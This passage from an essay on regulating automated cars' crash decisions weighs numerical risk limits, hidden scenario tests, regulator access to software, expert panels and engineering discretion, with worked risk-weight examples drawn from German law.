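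A cautious company would therefore choose path A. Path B is harder to judge, since it endangers the passenger rather than an outsider and reduces harm only if the highest individual risk is the right measure. The UN conditions would also favour braking if they applied, because path B is more dangerous overall and path C may cause a collision with the cyclist.

Even path A can be illegal, depending on why the car takes it. Suppose one company treats everyone equally but forbids its cars to endanger uninvolved parties. That excludes path C, so its car brakes because braking's score of 0.52 is lower than the wall's 0.60. Another company has no such ban but gives its passenger four times as much weight as anyone else. Braking then scores 0.50 + 4 × 0.02 = 0.58, the wall 1.50 and path C 0.60, so this car also brakes. The second company has broken the rule on occupants, but nobody could detect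 this by watching the two cars.

### Numerical limits

The German decree already contains some numbers, which shows that lawmakers can put them in the law, as Kirchmair wants. In normal operation, a vehicle carrying standing or unbelted passengers may not accelerate at more than 2.4 metres per second squared. When a car has to give way, it must stay more than three seconds from a calculated impact with whoever has priority. But the decree sets no numerical limit on how much danger a car may impose on a cyclist to spare a pedestrian, although robot arms do have limits of this kind.

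A limit for cars could allow swerving only if it at least halves the total risk and adds no more than a 1% risk for anyone who was safe. In the constructed emergency, the car would have to brake, because path B raises the total risk and path C lowers it by only 13% while adding a 35% risk for the cyclist. In the centre-line case, swerving replaces a 30% risk to the pedestrian with a 0.1% risk to the cyclist, so the car could swerve.

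Other limits could be just as reasonable, and any limit will treat some nearly identical cases differently. A legislature can defend that as it defends a speed limit. A more serious problem is that the company's own software estimates the risk. If it estimates 0.8% when the true figure is 3%, the car will break the limit without anyone noticing.

Regulators can check risk estimates in simulation. If they run 300 comparable swerves and none ends in a collision, they can be about 95% confident that the true risk is below 1%. This takes little computing time, but the result depends on how realistic the simulated cyclists are. Independent monitoring of cars on the road, proposed in the paper on legal driving behaviour, is better suited to enforcing limits on speed and distance, because a monitor can measure both directly but would have to rely on someone's estimate of a cyclist's chance of dying.

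### Scenario tests

Regulators could instead specify what a car should do in a set of test scenarios and leave the software to the company. Under the German decree, a manufacturer must submit a catalogue of test scenarios with its application, and the Federal Motor Transport Authority may test any requirement in practice. This lets the authority check the car's behaviour without interpreting millions of lines of code. But the company writes the catalogue, so regulators also need their own scenarios that they don't reveal beforehand.

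A single test can't distinguish the two companies whose cars both brake, but testers can work out how much weight each car gives its passenger by varying the danger and finding where the car's choice changes. Suppose they remove the cyclist's lane, so that the car can only brake or hit the wall, and then gradually vary the wall's danger to the passenger, *x*. A car programmed to weigh everyone equally hits the wall until 0.30 + *x* reaches 0.52, at an *x* of 0.22. A car programmed to give its passenger four times the weight switches to braking when 0.30 + 4*x* reaches 0.58, at an *x* of only 0.07.

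This also works for planners that learn from human drivers and have no explicit weight to inspect, but it assumes that the software's risk estimates match the testers'. A car that brakes too early may favour its passenger or may overestimate how badly the wall would hurt them. The difference matters little for the passenger's safety, but each cause needs a different remedy, so testers would need to see the risk estimates as well as the manoeuvre.

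### Access to the software

Germany's authority can demand access to a manufacturer's software and algorithms when it checks cars on the market. Changes to a car after the original approval also need the authority's approval, and it must revoke an approval if the company withheld information essential to it. An inspector with these powers could find a passenger weight of four in an afternoon, if the planner has an explicit weight and the inspector knows where to look.

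None of this discloses the weights to the public. A company could publish the few figures that matter most, such as how much a passenger's life counts against a pedestrian's, without releasing its code to competitors or hackers. Pedestrians could then see what risk a company's cars impose on them, and legislators could compare companies. But disclosure alone wouldn't make the figures fair. Unless the law also set a limit, a company might announce that it counts a passenger's life three times as much as a pedestrian's and sell more cars because of it.

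### A panel for hard cases

A legislature could also appoint a panel of experts and members of the public to decide hard cases one at a time. Courts develop vague laws this way, but usually years after a crash. A panel could rule before the cars are on the road, and companies would have to make their planning software follow its decisions.

Engineers can derive numbers from such rulings even if the panel never discusses a formula. Suppose planners multiply any new risk to an uninvolved party by *u*. In the constructed emergency, path C then scores 0.10 + 0.35*u*, against 0.52 for braking. If the panel rules that the car should brake, *u* must be above 1.2. If it rules that the car in the centre-line case should swerve, 0.001*u* must be less than 0.30, so *u* must be below 300. A ruling on a third case, in which the cyclist's risk is 5% and the pedestrian's is 30%, would show whether *u* is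 above or below 6. The method would also reveal contradictory rulings, such as one that requires *u* to be above 6 and another that requires it to be below 4.

Earlier expert groups give some reason to doubt that a panel of specialists could agree on how machines should respond to collisions. Germany's Ethics Commission couldn't agree on how its own rules fitted together. The group that advised the European Commission in 2020 declined to give concrete solutions for every dilemma and asked for public involvement instead. But both groups were looking for general principles, and people who disagree about principles can often agree about a particular case. A panel would need a mandate from the legislature and should publish its reasons. Otherwise it would replace one unaccountable group of specialists with another.

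### The case for leaving engineers discretion

Precise rules can produce absurd results when software follows them literally. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) illustrates this with the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, under which a robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Asimov's law would forbid a car from braking suddenly to avoid a crash, because that could give the occupants whiplash. No list of rules covers every situation, so engineers need room to handle those that lawmakers didn't foresee.

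Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, likewise oppose a separate traffic code for automated vehicles. They consider speeding and driving onto the pavement, both of which can sometimes make people safer. They would give the car an ethical goal function, a formula that scores how good an outcome is, and let developers find the best way to achieve a high score, including which manoeuvre to use. But someone still has to write the formula, and if the company writes it, the company is again deciding which outcomes are better.

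Discretion also limits the damage from a mistake. If one manufacturer sets a bad threshold, its competitors' cars may show that a different one works better. A bad threshold in a statute applies to every car in the country, and changing it may take years. Sensors and prediction software will probably improve in the meantime, so a ban on swerving that protects people today could cause deaths later.

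German law already allows wide discretion during testing, since the motor transport authority may exempt test vehicles from section 1e altogether. The exemption covers many of the automated vehicles now on German roads, because companies have introduced few for regular use while trials continue in many cities. Engineers need to try things that the rules for finished cars don't permit, but there is little reason to suspend the ban on weighing people by age or gender during tests, because pedestrians have no more chance to refuse a test car than an approved one.

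Liability could discourage companies from using their discretion badly, but only if they pay for the results. In Germany the keeper of a vehicle is liable to victims even without fault, and the keeper's insurer normally pays, which protects victims well. But the Bundestag's researchers say it remains unclear how insurers and manufacturers should divide the responsibility, so a company that sets a dangerous weight may not bear the cost.

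The decree's three-second rule combines a fixed number with engineering judgement. A manufacturer may depart from it, but must justify the departure and document it with a systematic safety assessment. A limit on the risk to bystanders could work the same way. An engineer with good evidence that a 2% limit would save more lives than a 1% limit could apply to use the 2% limit, and the authority would see the number and the reason for it before the car went on the road.
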